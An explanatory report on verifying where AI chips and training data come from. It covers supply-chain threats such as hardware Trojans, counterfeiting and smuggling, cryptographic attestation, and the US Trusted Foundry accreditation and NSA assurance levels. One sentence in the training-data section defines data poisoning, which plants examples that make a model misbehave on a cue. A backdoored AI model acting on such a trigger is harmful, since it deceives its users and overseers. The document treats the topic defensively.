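# Trusted foundries and provenance standards for AI chips and training data

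## How chips and models are made, and what a provenance claim says

The provenance of an AI system is the history of its chips and training data: where they came from, who handled them and what those people did to them. A developer might claim, for example, that it trained a model only on a dataset called D, using chips that nobody had tampered with.

An outsider checking that claim would need to know which physical chips did the work, and that each one matches a design with nothing hidden in it. They would also need "Dataset D" to identify a specific collection of bytes, and evidence linking those bytes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. The word "only" is even harder to verify, because a developer can hand over every file in D without showing that no other file was used.

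*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, which is a looser standard than mathematical proof. Assessing each part of the developer's claim therefore means asking what evidence could exist and who could fake it. The answers depend on how companies make chips and models.

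### From specification to server

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, and several more firms work on the chip before and after manufacturing. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one purpose or customer. The catalogue has 18 categories of compromise, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, a company that sells chip designs and security products, reports that the accompanying guidance covers threats from the first design requirements to the user documentation.

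Work on a chip starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public list of attack patterns. One entry, which Akaoma's *CAPEC-671 Requirements for ASIC Functionality Maliciously Altered* reproduces, describes an intruder who gets into the system where a chip maker stores its customers' requirements and changes them. The chip will then come out wrong even if everyone who works on it afterwards is honest. MITRE rates this attack as unlikely but severe, and its *CAPEC-539* gives the same ratings to an attack that adds a malicious function through the development environment.

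Engineers then write the chip's logic as code, though they rarely write all of it themselves. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, lists memory controllers and clock circuits among the blocks that designers often license from specialist suppliers. A supplier could hide extra logic in such a block, and the licence usually forbids the buyer to publish the block's design.

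Design software turns the code first into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout file, a many-layered drawing of the chip. Anyone who corrupts this software can corrupt every design that passes through it. Large language models now do some of this design work, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the developments that give attackers more ways in. The foundry supplies the building blocks for the layout under a confidentiality agreement. According to Flashbots, that agreement generally stops the designer from releasing the layout file, so outsiders have no public drawing to compare the chip with.

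The layout file is the last version of the chip that anyone can compare with another copy bit by bit, because the later versions are physical. A mask shop makes the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Editing or swapping a mask changes every wafer printed with it. The foundry then builds up the layers on silicon wafers, each holding many chips. Its staff could add circuitry to the layout before printing, or make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus.

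*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ranks the danger these insiders pose when they plant a hardware Trojan. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's design or fabrication. On a scale of 0 to 10, collusion among the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who joins the design blocks together) scores 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. A designer knows the logic well enough to pick a trigger so rare that ordinary tests will almost never hit it, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector could find it. According to the white paper, the scores give only an order, and another analyst could weigh the threats differently. Still, the order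 suggests that a scheme that monitors the factory but does not check the design overlooks the more dangerous insider.

Chips are tested after fabrication. A corrupt tester can do harm just by passing a bad chip, so Rekhi and colleagues treat the test floor as a stage to secure even though nobody can insert a Trojan circuit there. Around the same time, someone may load secret keys that the chip will later use to prove its identity, and that person can keep a copy of them.

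Packaging matters more for AI chips than for most others. The packager mounts the processor beside stacks of fast memory, which usually come from a different company, and seals them into one unit. The packager could substitute another part for either one. Flashbots says as many as ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. According to Rambus, the NSA's new guidance deals mainly with packages that hold a single piece of silicon, and multi-chip modules like these fall outside its primary scope.

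Delivery brings in server makers, distributors and freight companies. Any of them could swap a unit, open it or send it somewhere else.

### Trojans, counterfeits and diversion

These opportunities allow Trojans, counterfeits and diversion, and a check that catches one can miss the others. A chip with a Trojan may come from the right factory with its papers in order. A counterfeit is sold as something it isn't. It may be a copy, a surplus unit that the foundry sold without authorization, or an old chip that someone pulled from discarded equipment and sold as new. In diversion, genuine, unaltered chips go to a buyer who is legally barred from having them.

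A recent prosecution suggests that laboratory testing would do little to prevent diversion. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling servers with Nvidia chips worth more than $300 million to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterwards an alleged conspirator wrote in an email that all 27 had gone to China. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the paperwork gave a false destination for servers whose chips would all have passed any inspection for tampering.

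Counterfeiting can also serve diversion, so inspectors have to check that machines are genuine as well as count them. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer over a larger alleged scheme. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports the accusation that the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. One of the three, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

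### From web pages to weights

Training data also have a supply chain, though it is harder to see. Developers collect text, images and code by copying web pages, buying licences, paying people to write, and generating material with other models. A website's owner can change a page just before a developer copies it. A data supplier can pad a delivery with work it does not own. An attacker can plant examples that teach the model to misbehave on a particular cue, a technique researchers call data poisoning.

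Next the developer filters the collection. Programs remove duplicates, spam and unwanted subjects, then convert the rest into a form the training software can read. The engineer who sets the filter decides what stays, and a small change in a threshold can remove millions of documents without leaving a trace in those that remain. Filtering also invalidates earlier evidence. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the example of a photograph digitally signed by a camera. Once somebody crops or resizes it, the camera's signature no longer matches, and a viewer has to rely on whatever software signed the edited version. The paper concludes that current pipelines are not fully verifiable at this stage.

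The developer then mixes the sources, deciding what share of the training each will supply, perhaps a little from encyclopedias and a lot from general web pages, and how often to repeat the same text. Anyone who can edit the settings file can multiply the weight of one source or set it to zero. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say that they trained on D and end up with quite different models.

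During training, the software draws small batches from the mixture and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. An engineer could slip other files into the stream. The developer could also start from an older model's weights instead of random numbers, in which case the older model's training data would shape the new model even if nobody opened those files again. Fine-tuning, the last stage, is a further round of training on a smaller set of examples and human ratings, and it shapes how the model behaves with users. Contractors often write these examples, and other models can produce them. If a developer describes the main training data but leaves out the fine-tuning set, the model was not trained "only on D" in any ordinary sense.

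A verifier can examine a chip under a microscope, but a single training document leaves no separate part in the model's weights to find, because each weight results from a great many small adjustments. A copied file is also identical to its original, so it has no wear or solder marks that would show where it has been.

### Provenance, integrity, quality and lawful use

People who talk about clean chips or clean data often conflate four properties, including provenance and integrity. Provenance is where a chip or dataset came from, who handled it, and what they did to it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it since a stated point, so it doesn't rule out earlier tampering. If someone poisons a dataset on Monday and the developer seals it on Tuesday, the poisoned dataset still has integrity from Tuesday on.

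Quality is also a separate matter. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) finds that defective computing chips pass factory tests at a rate at least ten times the industry's target, and that some of them later produce wrong results without warning. Those chips came from the right factory and no one tampered with them. Finally, lawful use depends on facts outside the object. The servers in the Lui case were presumably sound, and the alleged offence was sending them to China without a licence.

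Balan and colleagues warn about training on data that are manipulated, biased, erroneous, or copyrighted and used without the creator's consent. No single check would cover all four problems, because manipulation is a failure of integrity, bias and error are failures of quality, and consent is a question of law. For example, an exact copy of a well-written novel, taken from a source that the developer names honestly, has none of the first three problems but may still be used without the creator's consent.

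### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

Nearly every proposal for checking such claims uses four cryptographic tools. To see how they work, suppose that the dataset D is one file containing only the word "hello".

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has a file's hash can check whether a file that arrives later is identical to the original.

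The developer adds a digital signature to show who vouches for the file, because the hash alone can't show this. The developer computes the signature from the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and without the secret key it is infeasible to produce a valid signature on something new. The stranger now knows that the holder of the key vouched for "hello", but not whether the holder was telling the truth.

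A commitment fixes data in advance without revealing them. According to Balan and colleagues, it must give away nothing about the contents, and nobody must be able to pass off different contents as the original later. A plain hash of "hello" would not keep the word secret, because an outsider could hash common words until one matched. So the developer hashes the word together with a long random number, publishes the result in March and keeps the word and the number private. In June it shows both to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and learns that the developer had settled on "hello" by March. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something similar for a whole data centre. Devices on the cables would hash all the information going in and out, and an auditor could later demand the originals.

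An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. It depends on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and starts the checks on everything else. When the machine starts, this part hashes the basic software and signs a report. In the procedure Flashbots describes, an attestation service checks the report against a list of public keys collected during manufacture and issues a certificate if they match. An outsider then has some reason to believe that a known chip is running a known program. The attestation doesn't show what input the program read unless the program was written to record it. According to Flashbots, the most obvious weaknesses lie with the people around the chip. Those who run the service could issue false certificates, and anyone who kept a copy of the key could sign the same report from a different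 machine.

These tools can link each record to the next, from the design file through the factory's records to the finished chip. If a Trojan is already in the layout when the designer signs it, that signature and every later one will still be valid. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, therefore goes too far in saying that such links prevent the insertion of Trojans.

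### How many items to check

Nobody can inspect every chip in a large order or read every document in a large dataset, so a verifier takes a sample. Let f be the fraction of items that are bad. One item picked at random is good with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks are all good with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the items are bad, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are bad, the same chance requires 2,995 checks.

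The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the items and that the check recognises a bad one every time. If the check works only half the time, f is halved and the 299 checks become 598. Many bad items can also remain after a clean result. After 299 good chips, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the batch are bad, but in a dataset of a billion documents, that could still mean almost ten million bad ones. Sampling is weakest against an attacker who alters very little. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip in a batch of 10,000, a verifier would have to examine 9,500.

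A Trojan inserted at the design stage is in every copy of the chip, so a verifier needs to examine only one. But comparing copies with each other will show no difference. The verifier needs an independent reference to compare the chip with, and must be able to recognise the fault when they see it.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the countermeasures for chips in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found none sufficient alone. People who work on the problem disagree about which to emphasize. Some want a government to accredit the chip maker, so that trust in the chip depends on the people and facilities that produced it. Others would examine the design and the finished chip, whoever made them. Those who worry most about counterfeits and smuggling want each chip to carry an identity, with records that follow it from owner to owner. For training data, some ask developers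 to sign and publish records of what they collected and how they processed it. Others would require developers to prove that the stated training run on the named data produced the model's weights.

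## The case for accredited chip makers

Accrediting chip makers has been US defence policy for more than twenty years. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) and the companies it accredits hold that no test of a finished chip will find every kind of tampering. On this view, a buyer who cannot risk a compromised chip should control the people, buildings and procedures that produce its chips.

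Accredited suppliers made this case at a defence industry conference in October 2024. Their slides, *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), from the National Defense Industrial Association (a trade body), describe tests for defective and counterfeit parts as inadequate. They also say that so many companies contribute to a single component that securing commercial products is "challenging, if not impossible". The slides list seven threats, including a corrupted design, tampering during chip programming, and obsolete parts from risky markets, and claim that accredited suppliers mitigate all seven. They give no test results or incident counts to support this, and the presenters' companies sell accredited services.

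The case for accredited chip makers is easier to defend where inspection can't detect a breach. Copying a chip's secret key or photographing a classified layout leaves the chip unchanged, so the only protection is to control who has access. Rare alterations are almost as hard to detect, because an inspector looking for a single altered chip has to examine nearly the whole batch, and a thorough examination often destroys the chip.

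The Department of Defense uses the word "trusted" in two ways. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* applies it to suppliers, and defines it as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a component. The department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) applies it to the parts themselves, which must work as intended and have no exploitable vulnerabilities, intentional or not. Accreditation gives evidence about the supplier, so the case for accredited chip makers depends on buyers being able to infer that vetted people who follow audited procedures will produce unaltered chips.

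### How accreditation works

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency within the department, accredits sources and expects them to keep an unbroken chain of custody, protect the customer against supply disruptions, prevent tampering, and stop outsiders from reverse-engineering the chip or learning what it does. Only the custody and tampering requirements bear directly on whether a chip is what its maker claims. The programme also exists to keep military designs secret and military customers supplied, and much of its cost and structure comes from those aims.

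To qualify, a company needs security clearances for its site and staff. According to NDIA, it also needs a written custody plan, controls on its manufacturing process, a system for tracking every version of a design, and internal and external audits. DMEA grades each accreditation and reviews it every year. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that makes its own chips, has the top grade, Category 1A. The laboratory's *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation* explains that the approval covers both classified and unclassified circuits.

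DMEA accredits suppliers separately for each service they offer. These services include design, mask making, fabrication, later wafer processing, packaging, testing, brokering and combining small orders. In September 2023 there were 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, three universities and four government organisations, according to NDIA (2023). Together they held 193 accreditations. Many of these companies also run an ordinary commercial line, and customers who want the accredited one have to ask for it.

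The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Foundry Flow* describes how an order moves through GlobalFoundries, the programme's main foundry:

1. The customer gets access to the foundry's design kit, which contains the rules and building blocks for one manufacturing process, and to ready-made design blocks that the government has bought.
2. The customer designs the chip with standard commercial software. The foundry takes no part in this.
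3. The customer hands over the finished layout file, and the accredited foundry's custody begins.
4. The foundry makes the chips. For a prototype, several customers can share one wafer and split the cost.
5. The customer typically gets back bare chips from a shared wafer, or whole wafers from a dedicated run. Nobody has yet tested whether they work.

An accredited foundry therefore covers only the middle of the chain. If the layout file contains a hidden Trojan, the foundry will reproduce it even when its security and custody records are in order. Given the danger that Rekhi and colleagues see in a corrupt designer, this is a serious gap unless the design house is also accredited. The untested chips then go to a packager and a tester, which also need accreditation for full protection. The programme offers some packaging and testing, but DMEA describes both as limited.

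### When the department requires an accredited supplier

The requirement is in DoD Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (Department of Defense, 2024). The version that took effect in February 2024 covers national security systems, any other departmental system where a security failure would have a high impact, and some further systems that officials judge critical. Custom-designed, custom-manufactured chips for these systems must come from a supplier that DMEA has accredited, as must the services used to make them and products tailored to a particular military use.

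If no accredited supplier is available, however, the head of the military department or agency that wants the chip may approve another source after considering the risks. The older text, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012, amended 2016), had no such exception in its clause on custom chips. DMEA's web page still quotes the old wording, which makes the rule look stricter than it now is.

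Suppose the Navy commissions a custom chip for a radar. If an accredited foundry offers a suitable process, the Navy has to use an accredited supplier. If none does, the Secretary of the Navy can approve a commercial foundry. If a Navy office instead buys AI servers that any company can buy, the clause on custom chips doesn't seem to apply, because nobody designed or made those processors specially for the military. The office would still have to manage the risk in the other ways the instruction calls for: intelligence on the suppliers of critical components, testing of off-the-shelf hardware, and a level of assurance that suits each component's role.

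The Department of Defense no longer treats accreditation as the only basis for confidence in a chip. Under its 2025 instruction, officials should still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can, but for its needs in general the department accepts accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or risk-based methods that a senior official approves. Evidence-based assurance means a reasoned evaluation of data about the chip and its supply chain. The department lists five kinds of evidence to consider, including test results, the chip's security features, and the use of an accredited supplier.

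### From IBM to Intel

The policy dates from October 2003, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that made "trust" a minimum requirement for its integrated circuits. Interim guidance followed in January 2004. According to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, the most critical military systems were to use only trusted foundry services for their custom chips.

In 2004, IBM was the only US-based company that could meet the Department of Defense's need for leading-edge chips. The department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme that year with a sole-source contract with IBM, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). This was testimony to a House subcommittee by Marie Mak, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The programme opened to makers of older kinds of chip in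 2006 and had 64 suppliers by August 2014. Fifteen suppliers besides IBM could fabricate chips, but industry officials told the GAO that customers made little use of any supplier except IBM because the others lacked its technology.

IBM then left the business, announcing in October 2014 that it planned to transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based but foreign-owned company. The deal closed in July 2015. Mak told the subcommittee that there was no near-term alternative to the services IBM had provided. She said the department's strategy had tried to keep out malicious content and protect secrets, but had not addressed the risk of relying on one source. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had called for urgent action on the chip supply ten years earlier.

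GlobalFoundries continued accredited production, though the technology aged. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the government was working with a single plant that could make nothing more advanced than 32-nanometre (nm) chips. The names of these generations, or process nodes, look like measurements but are now labels. A smaller number means denser and generally faster circuits. Merritt also described a plan to develop techniques that would let the military use any foundry for classified chips by 2019. In 2024 the department's instruction still required accredited suppliers for custom parts.

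In 2018 GlobalFoundries, the programme's main supplier, stopped developing its 7 nm process, so it would no longer keep up with the leading edge. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) assessed what the department could do if its arrangement with GlobalFoundries failed. The options included putting the contract out to bid again, buying the GlobalFoundries plants, building a government-owned plant and buying commercial parts. Another was split fabrication, in which a commercial foundry makes the transistors and a government plant adds the upper layers of wiring, so that the commercial foundry never sees the whole circuit.

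The department stayed with GlobalFoundries. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reported that the company's largest American plant, in Malta, New York, gained Category 1A status in 2023. The approval included a 12 nm process. In September the company won a new ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.13 billion, according to DMEA. GlobalFoundries (2023) reported that the first award was $17.3 million and that this was the third such ten-year contract in a row for the business it took over from IBM.

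For newer technology, the department turned to Intel. The Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C) programme, which began in autumn 2021, funded work to prepare Intel's 18A process for outside customers. 18A is at least four generations ahead of anything at Malta. The programme had three phases: building the technology and design tools, bringing in customers, and making and testing early prototypes for defence companies. Intel (2026) announced the programme's completion on 28 July 2026.

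According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, RAMP-C participants included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The government paid for test chips, and an Intel executive said in 2024 that the money let companies work with an unfinished design kit, which they would normally refuse to do. In return, Intel learned how potential customers rated its 18A process for speed, power use, size and cost.

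Intel's Secure Enclave programme is meant to move those prototypes into large-scale production for the government. Intel and the government finalised the programme, worth up to $3 billion, in November 2024. Congress required the money to come from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, so Intel's commercial grant under the same law shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion. The programme covers design, fabrication and advanced packaging. Intel's announcement calls the result "trusted manufacturing" but does not mention DMEA accreditation.

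### Small orders, old processes and a single supplier

Critics of the programme have concentrated on its supply problems. Mak's account shows how these problems make each other worse. A leading-edge plant costs several billion dollars to build and can cost several billion more each year to run, so its owner needs enormous orders. The military wants small batches of unusual chips and may want them for decades. It therefore has little influence over what foundries build, and few foundries want its business enough to meet its conditions.

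Even if the department uses the full $3.13 billion allowed under the ten-year 2023 contract, it will spend an average of about $310 million a year. The annual running costs in Mak's testimony are ten or more times as high, so the whole contract might keep one leading-edge plant open for a year.

The department has responded by sharing commercial plants. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), which covers a review of the department's options by 27 experts, describes the Trusted Foundry as an overlay on the normal production flow at GlobalFoundries. The company takes ordinary, export-controlled and fully accredited orders and applies different protections to each. Intel seems to have taken a similar approach. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* reports that military chips bring in 1% to 2% of revenue for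 a foundry like Intel, too little to justify a separate cleanroom.

Sharing a production line with commercial work makes the programme affordable, but it weakens the simplest argument for accreditation, that only vetted people go near the chip. Protection then depends on how well the company separates accredited work from the rest, and on whether people or software on the commercial side can affect shared equipment. Public descriptions of the programme don't explain how GlobalFoundries or Intel separates the work. The companies may have good reasons for keeping the details private, but outsiders can't judge the separation without those details.

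Accredited suppliers' older processes are useful to the military because many weapons need old chips. According to a Department of Defense budget document for 2015, when no company will make a discontinued part, DMEA can buy a licence and produce it in its own plant. But older processes don't help programmes that need advanced computing. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quotes a working group's warning that the lack of accredited foundries at advanced nodes could "precipitate a crisis" for the department.

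Even with a long list of suppliers, the government may still depend on one company for a particular process. SkyWater, a foundry in Minnesota, gained Category 1A status in March 2017, two weeks after its founding, for a plant it had just bought from Cypress Semiconductor (SkyWater, 2017). It can make many mature chips, but a design for the 12 nm process at Malta would need a thorough redesign to be made there. If Intel's Secure Enclave programme succeeds, the government will also depend on a single domestic source for 18A, a newer node.

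### Insiders

Accreditation is weakest against a person who has passed every check. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA both held high clearances and spied for Moscow for years before they were caught. A chip engineer with the same intentions would have a clearance, a legitimate reason to open the files and a good idea of what the auditors look for.

Defenders can reply that the programme relies on more than clearances. Audits, version control and custody records make it hard for one person to act alone, and the value of that is easy to underestimate. Suppose that one cleared employee in a thousand would take a bribe to alter a chip, and that 200 people work on it. If any of them could make the change alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

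1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

If a second person has to approve the change, the chance that the 200 employees include enough corrupt people to make it drops tenfold, to 1.7%. The numbers are invented, but they show why requiring a second person to approve each change may do more good than a stricter background check.

The calculation assumes that people turn corrupt independently of each other. An intelligence service could recruit one employee and have them recruit another, or place two of its own people in the company from the start. It could also target someone with unusually broad access, such as the administrator of the system that records approvals. Accreditation makes such an operation slower, more expensive and more likely to leave traces. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because neither DMEA nor its suppliers publish figures on attempted tampering or on what their audits have caught. The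 absence of a public scandal is only weak evidence that accreditation works, since a successful Trojan would go undetected.

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024), which is sympathetic to the department's efforts, warns that making chips in America will not by itself keep defects, malware or spyware out of them.

### What AI accelerators would need

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, come from a supply chain that barely overlaps with the accredited one. Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main processors for them on nodes of about 5 nm and 3 nm. Most of the advanced packaging also takes place in Taiwan, and most of the fast memory beside the processor comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC has begun making some Nvidia processors in Arizona, but when the first wafers appeared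 in October 2025, the advanced packaging was still done in Taiwan.

Accredited foundries have been at least two generations behind. A chart in the NDIA slides appears to show accredited suppliers reaching only 12 nm and to label 10, 7 and 5 nm as the state of the art. On that evidence, no accredited foundry could have made a current accelerator in late 2024. Intel's 18A process is advanced enough, but Nvidia, the most important customer, has not committed to it. Nvidia ran test chips under RAMP-C and later agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, but Tom's Hardware notes that the agreement does not commit Nvidia to making its chips at Intel. Intel's entire foundry division earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026.

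Packaging is further from accreditation than fabrication is. Defence officials estimate that 88% of all microelectronics production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, according to a GAO study reported in Naval Technology's *Risky companies fall through the cracks as US speed up defence procurement*. Yet the government's purchasing database listed the United States as the country of manufacture for nearly all of the $1.3 billion of microcircuits the US defence department bought between 2020 and 2024. The department has more than 200,000 suppliers, and its efforts to trace them have given it little insight into the vast majority, according to GAO (2025). If the department cannot trace its own chips, a private AI developer with less power over its suppliers will probably struggle to do so too.

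To bring an accelerator under the accreditation model, the company that designs it would need accreditation, as would the firms that license design blocks to that company, the mask shop, the foundry, the memory maker, the packager, the tester and whoever loads the keys. Many of them could not qualify where they are now. A US facility clearance is open only to companies organised under American law and located in the United States or its territories, which rules out TSMC's plants in Taiwan and the Korean memory plants. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary might qualify despite its foreign parent, since GlobalFoundries did. The design teams would be harder to accredit, because Nvidia and its competitors employ thousands of engineers in several countries, many of whom could not get an American clearance.

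Unlike the military, AI companies order so many chips that foundries build plants for them. If a few of the largest buyers insisted on an accredited line, the objections about small orders would mostly no longer apply. They have had little reason to insist, because the department's rule applies only to the department, and no similar rule requires commercial developers to buy from accredited makers. Extra security would also slow production at plants that already struggle to meet demand. A government could change the incentive by accepting a developer's claims about its hardware only if accredited companies had made it, but it would have to wait years for enough accredited capacity or start with a small class of especially sensitive systems.

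Custody is a separate problem, because the foundry's responsibility ends when the customer receives the chips. After that, even an accredited accelerator could go to a smuggler or sit in a warehouse where someone replaces a part. A developer would have to extend the custody record to the data centre and update it whenever technicians repair or move the machines.

Accreditation also persuades only people who trust the accreditor. DMEA's certificate might satisfy an American official, but a Chinese official checking an American developer's claim would notice that the NSA helped to found the programme, and would worry precisely about an intelligence agency having access to the factory. The two countries could agree on joint inspectors, but GlobalFoundries or Intel would then have to let foreign officials into rooms that must exclude them to stay accredited.

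## The case for checking the chip whoever made it

A buyer can ask for evidence of what a chip's design contains, what happened to the chip during production, and whether the finished silicon matches the design, instead of asking who made it. With good enough evidence, the buyer could use any commercial foundry, including those that make AI accelerators. The evidence might also persuade people who would never accept an American accreditation. Supporters of this approach want to combine many checks, since they don't claim that one test finds every kind of tampering, and to spend most of the effort on the chips that could do the most harm.

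Some supporters work in or near the US defence establishment. In 2022 a congressional committee wrote that checks on commercial production would be more viable in the long run than dedicated accredited foundries, and it asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the idea. She assembled the panel of 27 experts that described the Trusted Foundry as an overlay on a commercial production line. Her review, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), reported the panel's view that most chips in military systems are ordinary commercial parts and that the military cannot meet its needs without commercial suppliers.

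The panel also thought that past efforts had concentrated on the wrong stages. It rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but only medium-low in mask making and wafer fabrication. It argued that an adversary in a modern factory would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip or the process undetected. These ratings are expert judgements, and the panel's slides include no incident data to support them. However, Rekhi and colleagues also considered a corrupt designer more dangerous than a corrupt manufacturer.

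### Using the factory's own data

The committee called its preferred approach "quantifiable assurance". Foundries measure their wafers constantly because small variations ruin chips, and an independent analyst could search the same records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay between two steps might mean that someone took the wafers aside. The records might also show that the foundry treated one customer's wafers differently, or made more chips than the customer ordered. Coleman says the new method replaces accreditation's trust in humans with trust in data.

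The Department of Defense tried the method in a programme called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes. Two design teams completed three chips with three sets of design software and two foundries, and all of them delivered the data the government requested. Most of these data already existed, and the pilot uncovered previously unnoticed inconsistencies and vulnerabilities. But the teams compiled their reports by hand in different formats, and companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier. The pilot also left out packaging, one of the stages the panel considered most at risk.

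An earlier military project turned to a commercial foundry for a new GPS receiver chip because no accredited supplier had the necessary technology. After officials refused an exemption, the programme analysed the threats and set out the protections it would apply instead, and the department approved this as a pilot. Getting access to the technology took more than two years. The programme then required its contractors to hand over their complete designs for inspection, but confidentiality agreements kept some licensed design blocks out of the files. This limited government engineers' ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently. A private AI developer would probably meet the same obstacle, with less power to demand the missing blocks.

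The department was reluctant to go further, and told its inspector general that it could not plan a move to the new method until someone had proved the method at least as protective as the Trusted Foundry. The committee replied that proving any security model is fundamentally difficult, so the department was demanding proof that nobody could provide. The committee has a point, because accreditation has never met that standard of proof either.

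### The NSA's three levels of assurance

Buyers who can't check everything need a rule for how much checking is enough. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) provides one for custom and configurable chips in military systems. It defines hardware assurance as a level of confidence, supported by evidence, that a chip has no unexpected features or behaviour that an adversary caused or could exploit. It sets three levels of assurance (LoAs), and the choice between them starts with the harm to the United States if the whole system fails or an adversary subverts it.

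At LoA1, a system's failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability, but essential military operations would continue. At LoA2, the consequences would be grave, but backup systems could take over and the damage would not spread to many other systems. LoA3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the existence of the US government, spread across many military systems, and interrupt essential operations.

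The official who approves the programme sets the level for the system. Engineers then ask how critical each component is, and can lower the level for less important parts:

| Level of the system | Component's failure has a negligible effect | Partial or acceptable loss | Significant or unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | No level | No level | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
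| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

An important exception is that a networked component can't have a lower level than another component if the two share an unfiltered connection or if either acts on the other's input. The NSA gives the example of a simple part that distributes power. It may handle nothing sensitive, but an attacker who controls it could still cause a catastrophe.

The NSA does not discuss AI clusters, but an invented example shows how this would work in one. Suppose officials rate the cluster LoA2. Each server has a management controller, a small chip that switches the machine on, reads its temperature and updates its basic software. If the controllers failed, technicians could do these jobs by hand for a while, so the engineers call the loss "partial", which is LoA1 in the table. But the controller has an unfiltered link to the accelerators, which are LoA2, and it can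 change the software they start with, so the engineers have to raise it to LoA2. They could avoid this by redesigning the server so that the controller can read temperatures but can't send anything to the accelerators. Otherwise, any chip with an unfiltered link to the controller must also be at least LoA2.

The level determines which attacks the protections must stop. The NSA sorts attacks by how much access, technology and investment they require, and by how useful they are to the attacker. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on targetability, meaning how well the attacker can control whom the attack hits and when.

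| Factor | Attacks covered from LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy way in, such as an internet-connected network or one employee without a clearance | One difficult way in, such as a cleared employee, or several easy ones | Several difficult ways in |
| Technology | Publicly available tools and published research | Tools that nobody sells yet but that an attacker could build with little risk of failure | Tools that research suggests are feasible |
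| Investment | Up to about six person-years of expert work | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and timing | Affects some systems, and the attacker can't choose which | Blind, with effects that are hard to predict |

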